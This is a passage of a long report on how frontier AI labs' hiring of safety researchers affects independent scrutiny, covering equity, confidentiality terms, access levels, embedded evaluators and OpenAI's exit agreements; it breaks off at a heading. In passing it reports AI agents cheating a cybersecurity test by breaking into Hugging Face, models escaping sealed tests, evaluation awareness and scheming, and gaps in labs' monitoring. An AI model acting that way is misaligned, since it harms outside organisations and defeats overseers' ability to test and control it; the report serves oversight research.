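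We can't say how much outside research lost from Carlsmith's move, because he chose not to discuss what else he might have done himself. His old team at Open Philanthropy tried to explain its reasoning well enough that a reader who didn't trust its staff could check it. That is valuable, but it isn't the same as testing a lab's models. He mentions two colleagues who also left in 2025, Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought and Lukas Finnveden for Redwood Research, so some of the team's expertise stayed outside the labs.

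One commenter thought Carlsmith had written a justification for not working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. The commenter wanted him to become a lobbyist or diplomat and work toward an international treaty to restrain all the labs. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently.

His essay partly answers this. He supports restraint, but thinks the world also needs to learn how to make advanced AI safe. He adds that a lab can itself promote restraint, for instance by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. This argument is weaker than his argument about the constitution, because it relies on Anthropic helping to restrict its own business. In a footnote, he says he is wary of relying on the company to do good things that would cost it heavily.

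### Freedom to speak

Before accepting, Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He may write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He will keep the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He says that no longer being able to do the public writing he wanted to would be a strong reason to leave.

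These terms seem generous, and a less prominent recruit might not get them. But the subject he needs permission to write about is Claude's constitution, which he will know better than almost anything else at the company, so the terms still limit scrutiny where it matters most. He also expects confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to limit what he writes.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an employer has influenced someone's silence. A commenter asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He replied that he favoured the right kind of ban but wanted to think more about the condition on public support. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, so working at a lab did not rule out signing.

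Bilal Chughtai collected arguments on both sides in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* before starting a job on a frontier lab's safety team. He warns that labs vary enormously in how much they restrict speech, and that employees may also avoid saying things their colleagues would dislike. An employee who admires Pause AI, for example, may find it hard to support its campaigns publicly.

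Lab employees can also find it difficult to work with outsiders. According to Chughtai, Anthropic's interpretability team generally did not collaborate externally or discuss unpublished research, while Anthropic's alignment team and DeepMind's interpretability team were more open. He expected every lab to heavily restrict work with outside policy groups. A recruit to one of the more open teams might keep helping outside researchers with experiments, but would probably have to stop advising a group that wanted to regulate the lab.

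He also worries that working at a lab will change what employees believe. They spend their days with people who are, on average, more optimistic about AI safety than they are, and may come to share that optimism without noticing. The optimists could be right. Carlsmith says the same could happen to his own opinions and doesn't promise that they won't move closer to his colleagues'. If they do, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he learned something or just adapted to the people around him.

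### Equity and other rewards

Equity gives employees a reason to avoid decisions that would hurt the company. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. One commenter thought this was not enough, and argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude's constitution is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe.

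In his reply he accepted that the conflict was real but decided to take the equity for now. He said he might give it up later if his role or his view of the risks changed. He wanted money for donations, security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He also pointed out that a cash salary could bias him too, because an employee who makes trouble may lose it.

He was also unsure what rule labs should adopt for everyone. Paying safety staff entirely in cash, with total pay equal to other employees', would reduce the conflict and keep the jobs attractive. If safety staff gave up their equity without getting cash in its place, they would take a large pay cut, and researchers who cared about both safety and money might work on making models more capable instead.

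An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that he had never noticed his equity affecting the changes he argued for inside the company. Another participant replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. That seems right, and it also applies to people who write essays about why they took a job.

Chughtai thought the conflict was worse at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google DeepMind or Meta, because employees of the first two could rarely sell their shares. This may be changing at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions its initial public offering in *AI #195*, which should eventually let staff sell more easily. Employees who have sold their shares no longer lose money if the company does badly.

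Pay also attracts people to labs. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thought the main reason to work at a lab was more money and status, and wished people would say so. Chughtai answered that he had covered both under career benefits, but perhaps should have listed them separately. He had argued that savings would let someone take risks later or fund good causes, and that people who expect AI to replace most intellectual work have even more reason to earn money soon.

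None of these writers says how much pay they would have given up for more freedom, or how much computing power would have changed their minds. Comparing several job offers made to the same person would help, as in the study of biology PhDs that Aghion and colleagues cite. A survey could also ask researchers to choose between imaginary jobs that differ in pay, compute, model access, mission and the right to publish. People might still give the respectable answer, but they would find it harder to do so consistently over many choices.

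### Reasons to stay outside

Joe Rogero takes the firmest position against lab jobs. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, he writes that software engineers often ask him whether they should work at a frontier lab, and that his answer is always "No". He argues that the labs' main product is research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on track to solve the hardest alignment problems. Even safety work, in his view, often enables or excuses further development.

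If Rogero is right, someone who turns down a lab helps even if they never do outside research, because the lab has one fewer person. His argument is therefore much broader than the one about scrutiny. A reader asked how anyone would align the leading AIs if the companies building them had no alignment researchers. Rogero's argument is stronger for an engineer who would speed up a lab's products than for a safety researcher whose methods the lab would use.

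One reason Chughtai gives for staying outside the labs is that outside evaluators can say publicly that a lab should not have released a model. He expects such challenges to matter more as the commercial pressure to release unsafe systems grows. He also writes that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs, which adopted them later. A lab would probably give a new employee an existing project, so someone with an unusual idea may do better elsewhere.

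He also doubts that a recruit can easily change a lab from within. Several senior people left OpenAI in 2024 after failing to persuade its leaders to give safety more priority. Employees do have power, but he notes that in 2023 they used it to help Sam Altman remain chief executive after the board tried to remove him.

Wiblin thinks criticism works because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for "the bad guys". A researcher who turns down a lab over its conduct, and says why, adds a little pressure. Wiblin also wants people to object from inside, so his argument doesn't always favour staying out.

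Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, turned down the labs and stayed in academia. Friends and colleagues had left both universities, and the two describe expertise as gathering in a "Silicon Tower". Staying out means falling behind in some ways. They report that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, so outsiders may have to study a way of working they have never experienced.

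Chandar is a labour economist who studies how AI affects work, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Bharat Chandar*. Frazier is a legal scholar who has discussed AI testing with a former OpenAI safety researcher, in Frazier and Adler's *Scaling Laws* (2025). Their choice keeps two people outside the labs who can examine the labs' effects on jobs and the law. But neither is a technical safety researcher, so we can learn little from it about what would keep a model tester outside.

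Google and Anthropic have also hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI and jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. The professors will produce research for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that company backing could distort it.

Some academics stay at universities because they like their work there. One at New York University told Fortune that he had received "many" offers from industry but that his university commitments came first. If labs now allow fewer joint appointments, as some professors believe, more people like him will have to choose between a lab and a university.

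### Whether someone else would take the job

Chughtai reports that far more people want jobs on lab safety teams than the labs can hire, but he could not tell how much worse the next-best candidate would be. If the difference is small, the lab loses almost nothing when a researcher declines an offer, and that researcher remains available to outside groups.

A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* used the same uncertainty to argue for accepting a lab's offer, since the next candidate may care less about safety. Someone who declines must also look for a grant in a field that is short of money, so either they or someone else will go without funding, and outside research gains nobody.

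This is true only if outside groups have no money for another good researcher. Another commenter in the same discussion described funding as abundant, and the MATS interviews suggest that supervision is often scarcer than money. A beginner might well compete with others for the same outside place, but a senior researcher who can supervise people would be more likely to create new places.

### Redwood Research's plan to dissolve

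In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who work at Redwood Research, say the group came close to closing so that its staff could join AI companies. It had developed its ideas about AI control, and thought the best way to get companies to use safeguards against scheming models was probably to go and build them there. The staff planned to publish a paper, attract some attention to it, dissolve Redwood and take jobs at the companies.

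They decided against this because of what Greenblatt calls "a bunch of different factors", which he doesn't list. He still considers the original plan reasonable, though their view has changed somewhat. Neither of them says that Redwood stayed outside the labs to protect its independence.

The plan affected Redwood even though its leaders never carried it out. Staff asked about job security, and their jobs were not at all secure. Redwood became less keen to hire, and people became less keen to join. An outside group can therefore shrink because its leaders are considering joining a lab, even before any of them has an offer.

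Redwood, however, shrank mainly for reasons other than lab hiring. It grew from six or seven staff in mid-2021 to about 20 a year later, many of them interns or part-time, but had four full-time staff by the time it wrote the control paper. Temporary contracts had ended, and other people had left because projects were going badly or because Shlegeris was not confident that they would work out. The only departure to a lab that the two men mention came later, when a colleague left for Anthropic, leaving just the two of them for a time.

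Redwood has since grown to 12 full-time employees, besides interns and MATS fellows. If it had dissolved, a headcount that year would have shown a loss of about four researchers, but not the loss of the jobs Redwood later created. Some of the people now in those jobs, though, would presumably have found other work outside the labs.

Redwood also lost potential hires to labs, and counts of departures from outside groups would miss these losses. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall serious talks about hiring Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic instead, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks a larger staff would have worked far better with either of them. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez did not yet have the experience he has now.

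Shlegeris has considered recruiting from labs, particularly Anthropic, which already has many safety researchers. But he was not confident enough that moving was a good idea to press the people he most wanted. Greenblatt observed that company chief executives pitch much harder, often because they have convinced themselves. An outside group that is candid about its doubts may lose recruits to a lab that shows none, even if the pay were equal.

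### What hiring managers cannot find

The shortage of supervisors that MATS Research found in its 23 interviews also keeps beginners out. Organisations with money to expand could not take on many beginners because they had nobody to train them. So managers looked for people who could set a research agenda and needed little supervision, and many promising applicants never got a first job.

The missing skill that MATS Research stresses most is "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question, plan a project of sensible size and know what to do next. A three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone has this skill or merely works well under a good supervisor, so employers rely heavily on the opinion of someone they trust who has worked with the candidate.

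For governance jobs, managers wanted people who had worked in government and knew how it makes policy. Many candidates with strong technical skills lacked this background. MATS Research spoke to fewer people about governance, so this finding is less certain.

Labs fill some of their safety jobs without hiring outside researchers. They usually have engineers they already employ build safeguards into products, because those engineers know the company's systems. Outside fellows have a better chance at the research jobs. So a lab's safety team could grow considerably while recruiting few outside researchers, and those few would come from the group most able to study its models independently.

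The shortage of experienced people may get worse. Managers expected AI to do more routine work within two to five years, which would reduce the demand for junior staff. They also found that senior engineers use AI tools better because they notice badly designed code. If outside groups hire fewer beginners as a result, fewer people will gain the experience needed to replace a senior researcher who leaves for a lab. But these are predictions, and MATS Research had not systematically checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

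MATS Research attributes the shortage to the field's rapid growth and does not name competition from labs as a cause. This is only limited evidence against the idea that lab hiring explains most of the shortage, because the interviews were about how to train people for jobs and some interviewees worked at labs. At least one organization, METR, does compete with labs for staff.

Growth in applicants and lab hiring could easily both contribute to the shortage of training places. Suppose 40 senior researchers outside the labs can each supervise three beginners, for a total of 120 places. If the number of good applicants rises from 120 to 300, 180 of them will miss out even if no supervisor leaves. If labs also hire ten of the supervisors, 210 will miss out. Growth accounts for most of the shortage in this example, and a manager asked about it might never mention the labs, even though their hiring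 removed a quarter of the training places.

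## What researchers can do with lab access and compute, and without

Some safety researchers need only an account with a public chatbot, or an open model on a rented computer. Others need data, records or unreleased models that only a lab has, so they must take a job there, persuade the lab to share, or study something else. How much lab hiring damages scrutiny therefore depends partly on which questions outsiders can still answer.

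### Levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | A question it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send questions to a released model and read its replies | Can users talk the model into helping with a dangerous task? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Can someone remove its safeguards with a little extra training? |
| Activations and weights | Record or alter what the model computes as it answers | Does the model recognise a test without mentioning it? |
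| Training data | Inspect the examples and rewards that shaped the model | Did training reward deception? |
| Unreleased models | Test versions that only the company uses | Could a model do harm inside the company before its release? |
| Internal records | Read logs and incident reports, and question staff | Would the company notice if a model misbehaved? |

Access at one level doesn't always include access at the levels above. An evaluator may be able to use an unreleased model through an ordinary chat window but not see its weights. METR's team at Anthropic can use many internal systems but can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

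*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's public interface. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. White-box access to the model's internals lets the auditor attack it more effectively, interpret what it is doing and fine-tune it. The paper also argued that auditors should have information about how developers built the model. Co-author Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which would benefit from such access.

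*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Such access gives the auditor concrete evidence about a specific system and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The auditor can also query a model repeatedly without a theory of how it works. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access may be necessary for an audit but not sufficient for a rigorous one.

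But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. Apollo Research lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among its reasons for wanting deeper access.

Since 2024 the argument about access has shifted from the finished model to the company that develops it. Apollo says some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. They also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model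 could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Access to that version's weights would not have helped either.

### The compute gap

Less than a decade ago, researchers could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips, Transformer reports. A research group with eight of today's chips would need about 34 years to match one day of computing by the 100,000 chips used to train a frontier model. A group with 800 would need four months.

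For most safety researchers, the cost of investigating a model is more relevant. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach, they used OpenAI's models to help read the agents' logs. METR estimated that this would have cost about $400,000 at public prices, and OpenAI paid for it. That amount is slightly less than AVERI, the auditing institute, budgets to employ someone for a year, and about six times the smallest grant from the Alignment Project. An academic with a typical small grant could not have paid for the same work.

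A well-funded nonprofit could pay for the computing in such an investigation. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to cover the computing for more than 170 of these investigations if it spent the money on nothing else. Labs can still spend much more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. These are planned amounts, and they presumably cover much besides computing.

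The gap in lab access and compute probably matters most for researchers who want to train and compare many versions of a large model, or to interpret one in detail. It matters less for evaluators who mainly need to run a finished model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can study an open-weight model's activations and fine-tune it without anyone's approval, and the developer can't take back a copy that researchers already have. An interpretability researcher can therefore develop a method on an open model and later ask a lab to try it on a closed one.

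Evaluators already use open models in this way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which involved the developer. The other three were on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release weights. METR says it sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement, but it produced nearly all its reports on closed models in partnership with the developers.

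Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. That delay matters little for many questions, such as whether a kind of safety training can fail or whether a probe can detect lying. But the estimate compares only publicly available models. If a lab's staff had a model three months before its release, outsiders relying on open weights would be about seven months behind them.

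The gap in capability may matter less than the gap in information. Apollo wants to know whether models ever try to subvert their own developers. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
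4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

A university group checking these claims for an open-weight model can test the second itself and learn something about the fourth by reading the model's reasoning. Checking the first requires the training data and rewards, which most developers don't publish with the weights, and checking the third requires the developer's records.

None of this would settle the claims for a closed model, which a different company trained on different data and monitors with different tools. A weakness in an open model is a good reason to look for the same weakness in a closed one, but the lab can always reply that its model is different, and an outsider may have no way to check.

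### Findings from inside, outside and joint work

A few recent findings show what kind of access different work required.

| Finding | Who made it | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (2026) | OpenAI | Internal logs |
| Claude models had escaped sealed tests and entered other organisations' systems (2026) | Anthropic | Records of internal tests |
| Experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them (2025) | METR | Public tools |
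| What DeepSeek and Qwen models could do autonomously (2025) | METR | Released models |
| How well anti-scheming training worked (2025) | Apollo and OpenAI | A way to train OpenAI's models |
| New weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents (2026) | METR, at Anthropic | Internal monitoring systems |
| New weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (2026) | METR and Redwood, at OpenAI | Internal monitoring systems |

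The two outside findings needed no special access. All the joint ones depended on something the lab controlled, but none required the outsiders to become permanent employees. These examples are not a representative sample, and the labs may have made many findings they never published.

The two incidents that the labs discovered are less clear-cut. Hugging Face, an outsider, noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, which only OpenAI could readily have done. METR has since helped investigate the OpenAI incident and was investigating Anthropic's by October, according to Tom's Guide. Outsiders can therefore study the relevant records once a company has found them, if the company gives them access.

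This weakens the case that safety researchers need lab jobs to do their best work. Many of them need access, which a lab can give to people it doesn't employ. But an employee who reads the company's internal messages every day may notice a problem that no outside evaluator would have thought to request records about.

### Partial insiders

A partial insider is a non-employee with some of an employee's access to a lab's models, data or staff. This access can come with confidentiality duties, so partial insiders may be unable to publish most of what they learn.

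In an early example of pre-release access, OpenAI let some safety researchers test GPT-4. One participant later recalled signing an agreement not to reveal that the programme existed. OpenAI has since released the participants from that agreement.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He was studying whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme, and had done almost all of the project at Redwood before getting this access. He expected the access to let him redo some experiments in simpler and better ways and add others.

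Greenblatt asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible and received no equity. He had not signed a non-disparagement clause, so he could criticise the company, but he needed its written permission to disclose confidential information, which the contract defined broadly to include research, algorithms and product plans. He published the study, though Anthropic could presumably have ended the arrangement and his access before he finished.

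METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports using documents rather than models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument about the risks from models that automate AI research. According to the review, Anthropic supplied five passages it had cut from the public report, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check for themselves.

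METR had broader access for its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It tested internal models and could read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies could not block the public report, which METR sent them as a courtesy a week before publication. They could redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

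Before approving the release of its information, any of the companies could also have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to preserve good relationships with companies, and says it did not design the pilot to hold them robustly accountable.

In a separate collaboration, proposed by an Anthropic employee, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its monitoring and security systems. METR announced in March that the tester had found several new vulnerabilities, and its report on the four companies added more findings. The tester could examine safeguards that customers do not see, but this access depended on someone at Anthropic wanting them tested.

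OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and Greenblatt at first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three attended every day, they spent 18 person-days on site studying an incident that involved hundreds of agents.

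The agreed scope covered seven questions about activity between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of that activity because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, so an employee would have had no advantage in this respect. Because the investigators had little time, they relied heavily on AI agents to read the logs. Greenblatt said the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong. Most of the analysis used an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident.

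The public learned much more from the investigators' long report than it would have from OpenAI's account alone. But OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, and critics objected that it could also redact the findings and decide whether to invite anyone after the next incident.

### What the September 2026 pledges produced

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the companies ignored their findings when making decisions. It proposed that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

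Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, including that a company should have time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety claim is false, since publishing that finding gives an attacker nothing to use.

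Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier see more and have the same publication rights as METR, which is in the third tier and also has employee-like access.

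Anthropic says in its October update that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR can't fully match Anthropic's understanding without seeing the models' architecture. Without that access, METR may find it harder, for example, to judge how much of a model's reasoning appears in its chain of thought.

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a for-profit company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, Tom's Guide reports, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet.

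OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, which OpenAI may redact |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
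| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's six people will supply about two researcher-years of work, far more than the three people who examined the Hugging Face breach did. Their access includes unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders can't replace these materials with an open-weight model. But OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, Mother Jones reports, and it chooses which employees Apollo may question.

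Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, an employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

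Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. It covers the computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, and will list the requests OpenAI refused.

The restriction on unreleased models is the most serious. Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can publish results only about released models. If the internal model turned out to be deceptive, Transluce could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings, but could not say so in its public report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

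Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, she says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

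Employees must also be willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, interviews may reveal little even if a lab approves many employees for them.

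The labs do have reason to be careful, because an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A lab can reduce the risk by keeping the material on its own premises and computers, as OpenAI does with Transluce.

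By December 2026, Anthropic had come closer to fulfilling its pledge than OpenAI had. METR's team was in place, and METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025, so it might have produced these reviews without the pledge.

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and published the results in October, before the company announced the four agreements. Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December and could not finish before mid-January. Apollo's four months would run until about March 2027 if they began with the announcement. OpenAI's new programme had therefore produced signed agreements but few, if any, findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in 2027, but have not settled the details.

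### Legal protection for outside testing

All these arrangements in the United States are voluntary. The White House accord that the main labs signed in September commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators, but it is not legally enforceable and gives evaluators no right to access if a lab refuses.

People who test public models may need to break a model's safeguards to show that the safeguards are weak, and this may violate the company's terms of service. The company could then close the tester's account, even if the finding was correct. Open-weight models can be used without an account, which is one more reason to use them where they suit the question.

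Partial insiders have some protection under US law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. Greenblatt's contract with Anthropic described this protection. But a dangerous model may not violate any law, and the act does not protect someone who publishes the secret. An evaluator who found such a model and couldn't persuade the company to address the danger might have no protected way to warn the public.

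For now, evaluators rely mostly on terms they can negotiate. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. These terms make a bad restriction embarrassing for OpenAI, but Transluce can't overrule it. The committee is also part of the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI shares.

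## Public criticism and expert testimony after critics join labs

Researchers who join a frontier lab can still criticise AI companies, and some do so loudly. But they may not be free to reveal that their company's newest model failed a safety test, even if they can warn that AI could kill everyone. Outside scrutiny depends much more on such disclosures than on general warnings. We therefore need to know what people stop talking about when they join a lab, as well as how often they speak.

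### What keeps a critic quiet

Confidentiality duties cover what people learn at work, and they usually continue after someone leaves. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, wherever the information came from. Suppose a former employee saw internal records of a failed safety test that the lab never disclosed, and she also thinks the lab's published safety plan is too vague. Her confidentiality duty stops her from revealing the failed test, while a non-disparagement clause would stop her from making either complaint.

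Equity discourages employees from criticising their lab, because they lose any unvested shares if it dismisses them. Even vested shares can be hard to sell while the lab is private, since employees usually depend on sales that it organises.

Labs may review what their staff publish, as Anthropic does when Joe Carlsmith writes about his own work there. Loyalty to colleagues can also limit what staff say publicly, and nobody can waive it as they could a formal rule.

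| Restraint | What it discourages | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty | Revealing what the person learned at work | The company; sometimes the law, for reports to the authorities |
| Non-disparagement clause | Any criticism of the company | The company, or both sides if each promised not to criticise the other |
| Equity | Anything that might cost the person their job or lower the company's value | The company, by changing the terms; the employee, by selling the shares or giving them up |
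| Review and loyalty | Drafts that managers dislike, or that would embarrass colleagues | The company can end its reviews; loyalty depends on the employee |

Other pressures may matter more than non-disparagement clauses, which have attracted the most attention. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR named three they considered stronger in the comments on the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024): confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. A lab can lose interest in working with a critic, enforce its rules on them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends inside the company. If this one person's ranking is right, a lab could drop its non-disparagement clauses and still hear little criticism from the people who know it best.

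### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. According to Vox's first report, which Willison (2024) quoted on 17 May, anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could forfeit all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

Equity often made up most of the pay that OpenAI staff expected. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The agreement also made signatories liable for any damages OpenAI suffered if they broke it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* originally interpreted another clause as banning anything that might harm the company's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships.

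OpenAI had used lifelong non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that the threat to departing employees' equity dated from 2019. The company's incorporation documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but OpenAI gave at least two of them only seven, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one man refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company told him instead that he could be shut out of future tender offers, in which OpenAI lets people sell their shares to investors. He would keep his shares but might never be able to sell them.

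Most employees who left OpenAI seem to have signed its non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

A day after Vox's report, Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. He may not have read every clause before signing, but the threat appeared in those documents as well as in a form letter from the personnel department.

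In a memo to former employees on 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not the person had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which typically stop a leaver from recruiting former colleagues. A spokesperson said OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release of "a majority" of past employees.

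The memo left OpenAI in control of share sales, although the company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), doubted that the promise was legally binding, since OpenAI had signed no new contract with anyone. OpenAI's emails told some people that it was releasing them and others that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. One former employee did not mention his release publicly at first because he thought he was still forbidden to admit that the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed.

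*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. This is poor evidence that OpenAI left the others bound, because most people who receive an email releasing them have no reason to announce it. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, later wrote that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements.

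The agreements matter for outside research because they still bound people after they left the lab. The post listed former OpenAI staff in senior jobs at the US and UK government AI institutes and at Apollo Research, though its writer did not know which of them had signed. Several people at other evaluators and institutes replied that they never had. One commenter pointed out that officials and evaluators had good reason to avoid attacking particular companies anyway. The clause may never have changed a test result. But until people began to speak about it, nobody outside could tell whether a former employee was silent out of tact, for lack of complaints, or because of a contract. Anyone counting former lab employees in outside groups would have assumed they were all free to criticise.

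### The "Right to Warn" letter

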